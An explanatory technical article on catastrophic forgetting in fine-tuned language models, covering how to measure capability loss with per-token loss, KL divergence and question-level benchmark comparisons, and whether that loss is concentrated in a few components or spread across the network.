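# Catastrophic forgetting after fine-tuning: is the capability loss concentrated or spread across the model?

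## What does it mean to ask where a fine-tuned model has forgotten?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of things a neural network has already learned when further training teaches it something new. It matters for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers usually train them in stages. They first train a model on a very large body of general text. Then they fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, narrower set of data, so that it follows instructions, writes better code or handles medical vocabulary. The model usually improves on the new material and often gets worse at some of what it could do before. Researchers want to know where that loss occurs, and "where" can refer either to the model's abilities or to its internal parts.

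In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in a small network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the old sums right. People also forget, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the network forgot because it stores every sum in the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so an adjustment that helps with 2 + 7 also disturbs 1 + 7.

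Language models rarely collapse like this in ordinary use. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of model and further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than the older literature would suggest. The question of location is interesting because the loss is partial; if a model lost every capability, there would be nothing to locate.

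### Training stages and the original distribution

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all the data and intermediate versions. The smaller model, with 7 billion weights, was trained first on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then on 100 billion tokens of a mix richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 billion tokens of a mix that included long documents.

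Fine-tuning comes in several kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses pairs or rankings of answers to push the model towards those that people, or another model, ranked higher. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and a reward, such as a check that a maths solution is correct, determines which of them become more likely. These categories overlap, because a common form of preference training fits a separate model to human rankings and then uses its scores as the reward for RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns directly from the pairs. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and RL in turn.

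These later stages can weaken a model's abilities even when they use far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the figures for InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from its model GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, SFT took 4.9 and the RL stage took 60, so fine-tuning accounted for less than 2% of the total. The RL stage still lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. OpenAI's researchers reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text back into the RL stage, but some remained, including on translation.

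All these methods can change every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory, leaves the base weights fixed and learns an addition to them. If *W*₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* can be very small. In GPT-3, where such a matrix can have 12,288 rows and as many columns, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough. At rank two that means learning about 49,000 numbers in place of 151 million.

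A LoRA update can be concentrated in one sense and spread out in another. The product *BA* changes *W*₀ in very few directions, but it can alter every entry of *W*₀, and engineers can add such a product to every layer. The choice of method can also limit where the weights change. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the MLP layers (the next part of this section explains both), so none of the weight changes in their models could be in an MLP layer.

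Here, "base model" means the model just before the fine-tuning in question, whatever its earlier training. The term often refers to a model that has only been pretrained, but the model just before fine-tuning is a more useful reference point for studying forgetting. The weight update is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights, *W* − *W*₀. The original distribution is the kind of text, or the mix of tasks, from which the base model learned. Forgetting is any fall in measured performance on that distribution, whatever the cause.

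The base model often already follows instructions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on science questions and then test it on common sense, factual accuracy and instruction following. In such a case, "original" has to mean the chat model's behaviour. Raw web pages would be a poor test, because the chat model may already predict them less well than the pretrained model it was built from, and that loss happened at an earlier stage. Harmon and colleagues avoid this confusion by comparing each model with its own starting checkpoint, the saved copy from which further training began.

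Testing a model on its original training distribution is also difficult in practice, because many developers release the weights but not the training data, so testers have to guess at a substitute. Olmo 3's training data is public, but the line between pretraining and fine-tuning is still blurred because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of pretraining.

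### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the search for damaged parts depends on one feature of that design. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it in terms of a residual stream. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3). The vector starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back. By the end, the vector is a plain sum:

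*x* = *e* + (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …) + (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …),

where *e* is the starting vector, the *a* terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the *m* terms are the outputs of the MLP layers.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then copies a transformed mixture of the information at those positions into the current position. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and adds a fixed direction to the vector in proportion to the response. A "component" can be a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and the 32-billion-weight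 version has 64 layers of 40 heads, or 2,560.

At the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logit for token *t* is the dot product *u*ₜ · *x*, where *u*ₜ is that token's vector. (Real models also rescale *x* first, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out.) The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because *x* is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much each component added to it. Direct logit attribution, one of the main methods for locating a change, is based on this decomposition.

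Components are less independent than the additive picture suggests, because every layer works on what earlier layers have added. If fine-tuning alters a head in layer 3, a head in layer 20 may behave differently even though its own weights have hardly changed, so a change in a component's output can originate elsewhere in the model.

Components also work together in circuits, which are sets of components that carry out an identifiable task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated text. One head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer, which Elhage and colleagues named an induction head, uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in two-layer toy models without MLPs, and they report much less success with MLP layers.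 Still, the example shows why it makes sense to ask where a model has forgotten. If every weight contributed equally to every task, as McCloskey and Cohen's explanation might suggest, no part of the network could be more responsible for the forgetting than another.

### Nanda's open problems

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind that work, posed the question for language models in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list published around New Year 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network produces its outputs by examining its internals. Problems 5.15 to 5.20 on the list concern fine-tuning.

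Nanda's problem 5.15 is to train a small model on one task and then another, and to look at what happens inside. The second task might replace the first entirely, differ from it in one respect, or share the training data with it equally. Problem 5.16 is to find out whether fine-tuning harms specific capabilities on the original training distribution or makes the model generally worse. For 5.17, Nanda suggests comparing components' direct contributions to the logits before and after fine-tuning, to see whether all of them matter a bit more or a few matter far more. Nanda also suggests activation patching between the old and new models, which means running one model on a text while substituting internal values from the other, to see whether some components change a lot or all change a bit. The other problems are to check whether individual neurons keep their old roles or acquire new ones (5.18),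 to explore further (5.19), and to look for sudden jumps during fine-tuning (5.20). As a starting point, Nanda pointed to two small models, of one and four layers, with 163 checkpoints from their fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

The two questions that concern forgetting most directly use different texts. In 5.16, Nanda asks about abilities on the *original* distribution, where the model may have got worse. Question 5.17, about components, starts from the *fine-tuning* text, particularly passages where the model has got much better, and uses more normal text as a secondary check. Answering 5.17 as written would therefore mainly locate what the model gained. The components responsible for the gain may not be the ones responsible for the loss, so finding the latter requires applying the methods of 5.17 to the texts of 5.16.

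Nanda also guessed that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing circuits and turns them up or down, and seldom builds new ones. Rojas Nunez and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest the same. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, Jain et al. (2023) likewise found that fine-tuning typically adds what they call a wrapper on top of abilities that survive underneath. If the guess is right, much forgetting would consist of old circuits contributing too little or at the wrong moment, rather than being erased. But the loss could still be concentrated or spread out, because fine-tuning could turn down one circuit or five hundred.

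### Two senses of "concentrated"

A loss is concentrated when most of it comes from a small share of the units being counted, and spread when it comes from many units in small amounts. Some people count abilities to describe the model's behaviour, while others count components to describe the network. The result of one count doesn't imply the result of the other, as four invented cases show. In each, a hospital has fine-tuned a general model on discharge letters.

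The loss may be confined to one ability and one component. For example, a model can no longer close nested brackets in computer code, but everything else works as before. Copying the base model's weights back into a single attention head, which had tracked the most recent open bracket, restores the ability.

Damage to one component can weaken many abilities. For example, fine-tuning might weaken an induction head that much of the model's copying depends on. The model would then lose track of characters' names in stories, misspell variables it has already used in a program, and make poor use of worked examples in its instructions. Someone who looked only at the test scores would suspect general decay, even though the fault is in one head.

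Fine-tuning can damage a single ability through small changes to many components. For example, slight shifts in hundreds of components might lower the accuracy of each step in a calculation from 99.5% to 97%. Hardly anyone would notice this on a one-step task. But accuracy on a long multiplication that needs 20 correct steps in a row would fall from about 90% to 54%, assuming that errors are independent. Long arithmetic would be the only visible loss, and no single component would explain it.

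When forgetting is spread across many abilities and many components, the model predicts every kind of text slightly less well, and restoring any one attention head or MLP layer recovers a fraction of a percent of the lost performance.

Similarly poor scores across tests therefore don't show that the damage is spread throughout the network, nor does the loss of one skill show that only one part is damaged.

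Whether forgetting is concentrated in a few abilities or spread across many determines what sort of test can detect it. If a model takes 50 equally weighted tests, its average drops by one percentage point whether one score falls from 80% to 30% or all 50 scores fall by one point each. A developer who watches only the average cannot tell a model that has lost a whole skill from one that has become marginally worse at everything, and might reasonably ship the second but not the first. Detecting a loss confined to a few abilities requires many separate tests, including tests of skills unrelated to the new data. If the loss is small and even, the developer needs a large amount of test text, because any one small test would be too noisy to show it.

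Repair depends more on the count by component. If a few heads carry most of the loss, an engineer can restore their old weights, or freeze them before training starts, and keep most of what the model learns in fine-tuning. The engineer first has to identify those heads, and the size of the weight change is an uncertain guide. A change from 1.0 to 1.1 is fifty times as large as a change from 0.001 to 0.003, but it increases the weight by only 10%, while the smaller change triples it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) compares ranking weights by absolute and by relative change. It reports that the two rankings pick out partly different weights, so choosing by absolute change may do little to reduce forgetting.

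When the loss lies in small changes all over the network, a local repair has no specific part to target, and restoring enough components to undo the damage would probably undo the fine-tuning too. The obvious alternative is more training, for example with some of the original data mixed in, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This training can be short. Jain et al. found that abilities under a wrapper came back within a few steps of further training on a task that needed them. But a safety restriction can also be a wrapper, and they warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task may accidentally remove it.

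## How much worse does the model predict its original text, and on which tokens?

The most direct way to measure forgetting is to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same original text and compare their predictions. Unlike a benchmark, this comparison needs no exam questions or graders, and it gives a separate result for every token. Researchers usually average those results into one number, which shows how much worse the model has become overall but not which tokens it predicts worse.

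### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a model that has read the first five words gives "Canberra" a probability of 30%. Its loss on that token is −log 0.30, or 1.20 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In general, the loss on token *i* of a text is

ℓᵢ = −log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

and the mean loss *L* is the average of ℓᵢ over all the tokens. The usual measure of forgetting is the rise in this average, Δ*L* = *L*(fine-tuned) − *L*(base). Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, use it as a stand-in for the loss of general knowledge.

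Many papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L* and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A mean loss of 2.80 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 16.4, and 2.85 to 17.3. Perplexity carries the same information as mean loss, but increases in perplexity are harder to compare across texts because they depend on the starting value. An extra 0.05 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.05, which adds 0.8 to a perplexity of 16.4 and 5 to a perplexity of 100.

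The change on a single token is

*d*ᵢ = ℓᵢ(fine-tuned) − ℓᵢ(base) = log [*p*_base(*x*ᵢ) / *p*_ft(*x*ᵢ)],

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A positive value means that the fine-tuned model does worse. If *d* is 1.0, the probability of "Canberra" has dropped from 30% to 11%; if *d* is 0.05, it has dropped to 28.5%. The average of all the *d*ᵢ is Δ*L*.

These measures depend only on the token that actually came next. Suppose fine-tuning leaves "Canberra" at 30%, but lowers "Sydney" from 40% to 20% and raises "Melbourne" from 10% to 30%. The loss on this token hasn't changed, though the model's beliefs have. KL divergence picks this up because it compares the two models' probabilities for every token *v* in the vocabulary:

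KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) = Σᵥ *p*_base(*v*) log [*p*_base(*v*) / *p*_ft(*v*)].

Here it comes to 0.17 nats. It would be zero only if the two sets of probabilities were identical.

Marek, Cho and colleagues point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that when the base model generates the text, the fine-tuned model's average loss on it equals the KL divergence plus a constant. The rise in loss on this text is therefore an estimate of the KL divergence, which is never negative. On text that people wrote, the fine-tuned model can have a lower loss than the base model, making Δ*L* negative.

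KL measures how much a model's predictions have changed, not whether they have improved. A model that has learned a country's capital and one that has forgotten it may have moved equally far from the base model. Even a large KL can reflect a trivial change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a search for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, using KL estimated from each model's 20 most likely tokens. The examples included choices between single and double dollar signs around formulas, and between headings and bold type.

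KL also depends on which model comes first (swapping them in the Canberra example gives 0.19), and it has no upper limit, so a few extreme tokens can dominate an average. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) avoids both problems by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats). But it compares models on text that the RL-trained model wrote, so it doesn't measure how well that model still predicts its original text.

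Loss per token is comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that the small model OLMo-2-1B had nearly the same loss per token on Korean as on English, 2.59 nats against 2.46. Measured by loss per byte, it was the least familiar with Korean of the four model families they tested. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally share a tokenizer, so the problem mostly arises when researchers compare forgetting across families.

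### Finding the original text

Since most developers keep their training data private, some researchers work with the few model families whose data is public. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) tested OLMo, Pythia and MPT models on samples of their training data. Bethune and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

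Other studies use a stand-in for the original training text, usually general web text. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) scored three model families on the same web collection, DCLM. It is part of the training mix for OLMo-2 and a listed source for SmolLM2, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of it Qwen2.5 was trained on.

A poor substitute for the original training text can make forgetting look smaller than it is. For example, the two toy models Nanda suggested starting with were fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Testing them on Wikipedia as a sample of their original text would probably show improvement, even if they had become worse at predicting forum posts or code.

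It can also make forgetting look larger. In one experiment, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an SFT version of OLMo-2-7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry, then rescored 50,000 examples from its SFT data. Forgetting was greatest on the examples that the pretrained model had predicted worst, both within individual sources and across them. If this pattern is general, stand-in text that the base model predicted poorly will overstate the forgetting on text it predicted well.

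Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To limit forgetting, they also trained it on general text from OLMo 3's training data, because Llama's is private. Ordinary next-token training on this text made the model forget *more* than fine-tuning on Verilog alone, as measured by three knowledge tests. Using the same text for a KL divergence penalty instead almost eliminated the forgetting. They suggest that next-token training taught Llama a new kind of text, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions from changing. Loss can therefore fall on text that stands in for the original training data even as the model forgets other material. KL divergence is less sensitive to the choice of text because it uses the base model's own predictions as the reference.

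The base model can also generate the text. Marek and colleagues gave the Llama chat model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling pretraining data, including the start of a medical abstract, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. In their experiment, this text worked as well as the borrowed text under the KL penalty. As a test set, however, it will seldom contain text to which the model gives a low probability.

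### One average, several patterns

Suppose a tester has 100,000 tokens of good original text and finds that fine-tuning raised the mean loss on it from 2.80 to 2.85 nats per token. The total increase is 5,000 nats, which could have happened in at least three ways.

| What happened | Tokens that got worse | Total of the rises | Total of the falls | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token rose by 0.05 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.05 |
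| 5% of tokens rose by 1.0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% rose by 1.0 and another 10% fell by 0.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

To tell them apart, the tester can sort the tokens from the largest rise to the largest fall and plot the running total. If every token rose by 0.05, the plot is a straight line up to 5,000. If only 5% of tokens changed, the line climbs to 5,000 within the first 5,000 tokens and then stays flat. If improvements on some tokens offset part of the rise on others, the line climbs to 10,000, stays flat across the 80,000 unchanged tokens and drops back to 5,000 at the end, which means the fine-tuned model has forgotten twice as much as you would estimate from the average.

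To find which tokens a model has become worse at predicting, the models have to be compared token by token. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which studies deliberately removing biology knowledge from a model, checks whether a few extreme tokens account for a high average loss by plotting the distribution of per-token losses for each model. It finds a moderate upward shift, with no long tail of extreme values. This is a sensible check on the average, but two models can have identical distributions even if one has become worse at names and better at dates by the same amount.

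A steep sorted curve is also weaker evidence of concentration than it looks, because random variation alone can produce one. Suppose fine-tuning changes the loss on each of 100,000 tokens at random, and the changes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 54% of tokens get worse and 46% get better. The loss on the worst 5% rises by 1.08 nats on average, or about 5,400 nats in total, which is more than the net increase of 5,000 nats across all tokens. These tokens are at the top of the curve only because their random changes were the largest, and no kind of token was affected more than any other.

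Damage is concentrated, rather than jostling, if the damaged tokens share a feature that also predicts damage on fresh text. To find that feature, the tester needs to group the tokens in at least two ways, because a single grouping can miss it. If the 5,000 damaged tokens are all digits, and digits make up 5% of every document, then web pages, papers and code will each show a rise of 0.05, as if the damage were even. Grouping by type of token shows a rise of 1.0 on digits and none on anything else. If the damaged tokens are instead all the tokens in the Finnish documents, grouping by language reveals them, while digits, words and punctuation may all look about equally affected.

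### Which text and which tokens suffer

The rise in loss ranges from negligible to severe, depending on the new data. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 40 million tokens of new text. Its loss on other domains rose by 0.04 nats after training on maths, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean, but the Korean figure is inflated because that run used a higher learning rate than the others. Bethune and colleagues fitted a formula to 1,500 fine-tuning runs. For their largest model and 30 million tokens of new text, it gives a rise of about 0.07 nats after training on Wikipedia and 0.20 after a set of maths exercises.

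Measured over whole text collections, the loss looks general. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions trained with RL on human preferences. The RL-trained versions were worse at predicting all nine collections tested, from web pages and scientific papers to recent news. They were worse even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text that such training is meant to suit.

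Within those collections, though, some words become easier to predict after fine-tuning. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compared base and chat models on about 80 million words from OLMo's public training collection. Perplexity per word was higher in the chat models, rising from 9.9 to 13.9 for Llama 2 7B and from 9.8 to 12.8 for OLMo 2 7B. They then used an automatic search to find groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicted clearly better than the other. Of the 26 groups for Llama, 17 favoured the *chat* model. It was better at narrative style, web markup and certain common constructions, while the base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting. For OLMo, the base model was better at some specific names and words, such as "genus" in descriptions of fish, and the chat model was better at set phrases such as "have a word with".

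So the average hides some gains, as in the table's last row. But 17 out of 26 is a count of groups, which can differ greatly in how much text they cover. The chat model still did much worse overall, so most of the added loss must come from words outside the groups where it did better, perhaps in small amounts with no recognisable pattern.

There is better evidence that damage falls repeatedly on the same documents. Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured the rise in loss on 141,876 original documents after each one. They then tried to reproduce these roughly 12 million measurements with a simple rule in which each task has a severity score, each document has a vulnerability score, and the forgetting is their product. For the OLMo models, the rule accounted for more than half of the variation, and adding two more such patterns raised this to about 69%. Some of that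 fit may come from tasks that harm every document equally. But Jin and Ren also found that forgetting could be predicted, which would not be possible if it were random. Using results from only 30 examples for a new task, they predicted which answers an OLMo chat model would start getting wrong after fine-tuning on that task. Their predictions scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, against 6.4 for random guessing.

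It is less clear what makes a document vulnerable, since its similarity to the new task, measured in four ways, had almost no correlation with forgetting. The simple rule also fits newer models less well. Three patterns accounted for over 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT but only about 65% in OLMo 2, so in better models the damage seems to depend more on the new task.

Han and colleagues identify absence from the new data as one cause of a token's vulnerability. At each position in training, the update pushes up the logit of the correct token and pushes down every other token's logit in proportion to its probability, so a token that never occurs in the new data only gets pushed down. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small, steady push produces a full-sized step.

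To test this, they froze the output vectors (*u*ₜ in the earlier formula for logits) of all tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean training text. This prevented 38% to 71% of the forgetting in five small models. The effect depends on the new vocabulary. Slowing updates to the output vectors that received the smallest gradients prevented 30% to 43% of the forgetting after training on Korean instructions, but only 6% to 15% after training on English instructions. When an English model is fine-tuned on more English, most of the damage therefore probably has some other cause.

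### How much can a fixed correction recover?

If fine-tuning had simply made a model too reluctant to use certain tokens, a fixed bonus for each of those tokens would undo the harm without any retraining. Yang tested this on 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The correction changes the probability of token *v* in context *x* to

*p*(*v* | *x*) ∝ exp(*z*ᵥ(*x*)/*T* + *b*ᵥ),

where *z*ᵥ(*x*) is the model's logit. The bias *b*ᵥ is a bonus or penalty for the token that stays the same in every context. The temperature *T* is a single number for the whole model, and a value above 1 makes all its predictions less confident.

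Yang fitted the corrections on about a million tokens of web text and tested them on another million. Any model can gain from being tuned to a particular text, so the base model got its own correction too. The recovered share is the fraction of the gap between the two models that disappears when both are corrected:

recovered share = 1 − (gap after correction) / (gap before correction).

| Base model → later version | Added loss (nats per token) | Recovered by bias | Recovered by bias and temperature |
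|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B → SFT | 0.228 | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B → DPO | 0.419 | 6.5% | 23.4% |
| OLMo-2 1B → Instruct | 0.423 | 6.0% | 23.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B → SFT | 0.165 | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B → DPO | 0.329 | 3.8% | 33.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B → Instruct | 0.354 | 3.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Instruct | 0.050 | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Math | 0.485 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Coder | 0.135 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
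| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Instruct | 0.028 | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Math | 0.796 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Coder | 0.127 | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B → Instruct | 0.114 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| OLMo-2 1B, late pretraining → final | 0.012 | 0.0% | −0.5% |

The bias alone never recovered as much as 10% of the gap. Adding a temperature helped most with the OLMo-2 models that had been through preference training. In the best case, OLMo-2 7B Instruct, the two together cut the gap from 0.354 to about 0.227 nats. The fitted temperatures were between 1.09 and 1.28 for the OLMo-2 chat models and almost exactly 1 for the base models, which suggests that the chat models had become overconfident about web text. Yang did not fit a temperature without a bias, so the contribution of overconfidence alone is unknown. The models that Alibaba had trained further on maths lost the most and recovered almost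 nothing. Their changes seem to depend on context, which a fixed correction can't take into account.

Yang's control experiment shows that the combined correction can recover loss that wasn't caused by a simple shift in a model's outputs, so we can't conclude that about a third of OLMo-2 Instruct's forgetting is a simple, reversible shift. Yang built an artificial model with a vocabulary of 400 tokens and added random noise to its output weights, without introducing any bias or change of temperature. The combined correction still recovered 29% of the added loss, and the bias alone recovered 7.6%. A likely reason is that random noise spreads the logits further apart, by about 12% with the amounts Yang used. This makes the damaged model more confident than its accuracy justifies, so raising the temperature reduces the loss even though the overconfidence is only a by-product of the damage.

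Exceeding the control's 29% also doesn't make OLMo-2's 36% a simple shift. The control used one tiny model and one level of noise, and a different level might well give a different figure. It also fitted a bias for every token, whereas the corrections for real models covered only the 4,096 most frequent ones. The method does work when a simple shift is the cause. When Yang added a fixed bias to the artificial model, the correction recovered over 90% of the loss.

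The low recovery from the bias therefore rules out only one form of concentration, in which most of the loss comes from common tokens to which the model now assigns too much or too little probability in every context. The loss could still be concentrated in particular contexts, such as digits inside tables, or in rare tokens, which Han and colleagues found to be vulnerable. Yang also fitted a bias for the full vocabulary, but it did not improve predictions on held-out text for any of the real models, possibly because a million tokens contain too few examples of each rare token to estimate its bias.

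## Which abilities are harmed, and do average scores show it?

Developers can't tell from a rise in loss on web text whether a model can still solve an equation or keep to a word limit. Researchers therefore compare the base and fine-tuned models' scores on the same benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with agreed answers. But a benchmark score is an average over questions, and people often average several benchmark scores together. Either average can hide a large drop in a specific ability.

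In a side experiment, Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on four new tasks and tested it on five benchmarks. The loss was concentrated in IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. That score fell from 39.9 to 21.0 out of 100. The other four scores, for expert knowledge and reasoning, each moved by less than two points, and two of them rose. The mean of all five fell from 32.1 to 28.6, which could be mistaken for a mild decline in everything.

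Looking at each benchmark's score separately was enough to find that loss, but these scores don't show the full loss when a model gets worse at some questions within a benchmark and better at others.

### Counting the answers that change

Harmon and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after training, question by question. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong forgetting, and the share that go from wrong to right backward transfer. The change in accuracy is only the difference between these two shares. If accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have lost 10 correct answers and gained none, or lost 18 and gained 8. Harmon and colleagues argue that gains shouldn't cancel losses, since learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

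Guessing complicates the count on multiple-choice tests, because a lucky answer that later turns into an unlucky one looks like forgetting. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from *k* options. A random pick is wrong *k* − 1 times for every time it is right, so we can estimate the lucky answers from the wrong ones. If *a* is the accuracy,

lucky share = (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1).

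With four options and 80% accuracy, 20% of the answers are wrong and about 6.7% are right by luck. The model really knew the other 73.3%, which is also the most it could forget. To estimate how many lucky answers turn wrong, Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share by the fine-tuned model's error rate:

chance losses = (1 − *a*_before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after).

In the example, chance accounts for (0.2 / 3) × 0.3, or 2 points, of the forgetting, so 10 points of raw forgetting become 8. (Harmon and colleagues put the corrected figure at about 6, but their formula gives 8.) The same reasoning gives 2 points of chance gains, so a model with a raw loss of 18 points and a raw gain of 8 has a corrected loss of 16 and a corrected gain of 6. The two corrections are always equal, so they don't affect the net change unless one of the counts would drop below zero, in which case Harmon and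 colleagues set it to zero.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that the fine-tuned model is no more likely to fail on a question that the base model guessed than on any other question. But the fine-tuned model may well have to guess on that question too, and a guess among four options is wrong three times out of four. For example, if a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after fine-tuning, and guesses afresh on the same questions each time, it will on average lose 5 points and gain 5. The formula removes only 1.3 of each.

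Harmon and colleagues think that INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, hardly changed during its RL training, so its results give a rough idea of the leftover noise. After the correction, the model still appeared to lose 1.3 points and gain 1.4. This noise seems small for a strong model, perhaps because models tend to repeat the same guess. It may be larger for weak models, which guess more often. I would not read much into differences of a point or two.

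### Which kinds of question suffer

Harmon and colleagues applied this count to 12 benchmarks, which they split into nearly a hundred topics and sorted into broad groups. The table gives their corrected results, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba had only pretrained, and the chat model Alibaba made from it.

| Group of questions | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 3.9 | 8.7 | +4.8 |
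| Culture | 14.0 | 5.3 | −8.7 |
| Logic | 5.5 | 13.3 | +7.8 |
| Knowledge | 23.4 | 5.1 | −18.3 |
| Language | 9.5 | 7.2 | −2.3 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 5.6 | +0.3 |
| Maths | 6.2 | 17.8 | +11.6 |
| Science and technology | 4.5 | 10.4 | +5.9 |
| All questions | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 |

The chat model scores slightly higher on average than the model it came from, but about one answer in twelve went from right to wrong. The losses in knowledge were several times as large as those in science.

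Other models show a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 points on culture and gained 3.9 when Meta turned it into a chat model, but on maths it lost 7.3 and gained 19.3. The contrast is even stronger in a version of the same Llama model that DeepSeek trained on worked reasoning, which lost 29.0 points on culture and gained 35.0 on maths. Across the almost 30 combinations of model and training, total losses mostly fell between about 3 and 13 points. The worst case was OpenMath2, a Llama model specialised in maths, which lost 28.8 points and gained 4.2.

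The "culture" and "knowledge" groups are poorly described by their labels. The culture group contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The knowledge group combines general trivia with reading comprehension and a test of counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests partly by similar trends in forgetting, which makes the groups look more distinct than sorting by subject alone would. The results support the claim that losses are uneven, but they are weak evidence that cultural knowledge as such is easily lost.

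The gains in maths also need caution, because the models were tested in different ways. Most of the maths questions come from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. Harmon and colleagues had the pretrained models answer MMLU questions directly, while the chat models reasoned step by step first. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning before answering. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which Alibaba trained further on maths, was tested in the same way as its base model and gained only 4.3 points on maths, while the general chat model of the same size gained 19.0. But the different test conditions can't explain every gain. OpenThinker3 7B and the chat model it came from both reasoned step by step, and OpenThinker3 still gained 14.7 points on maths and lost 4.1.

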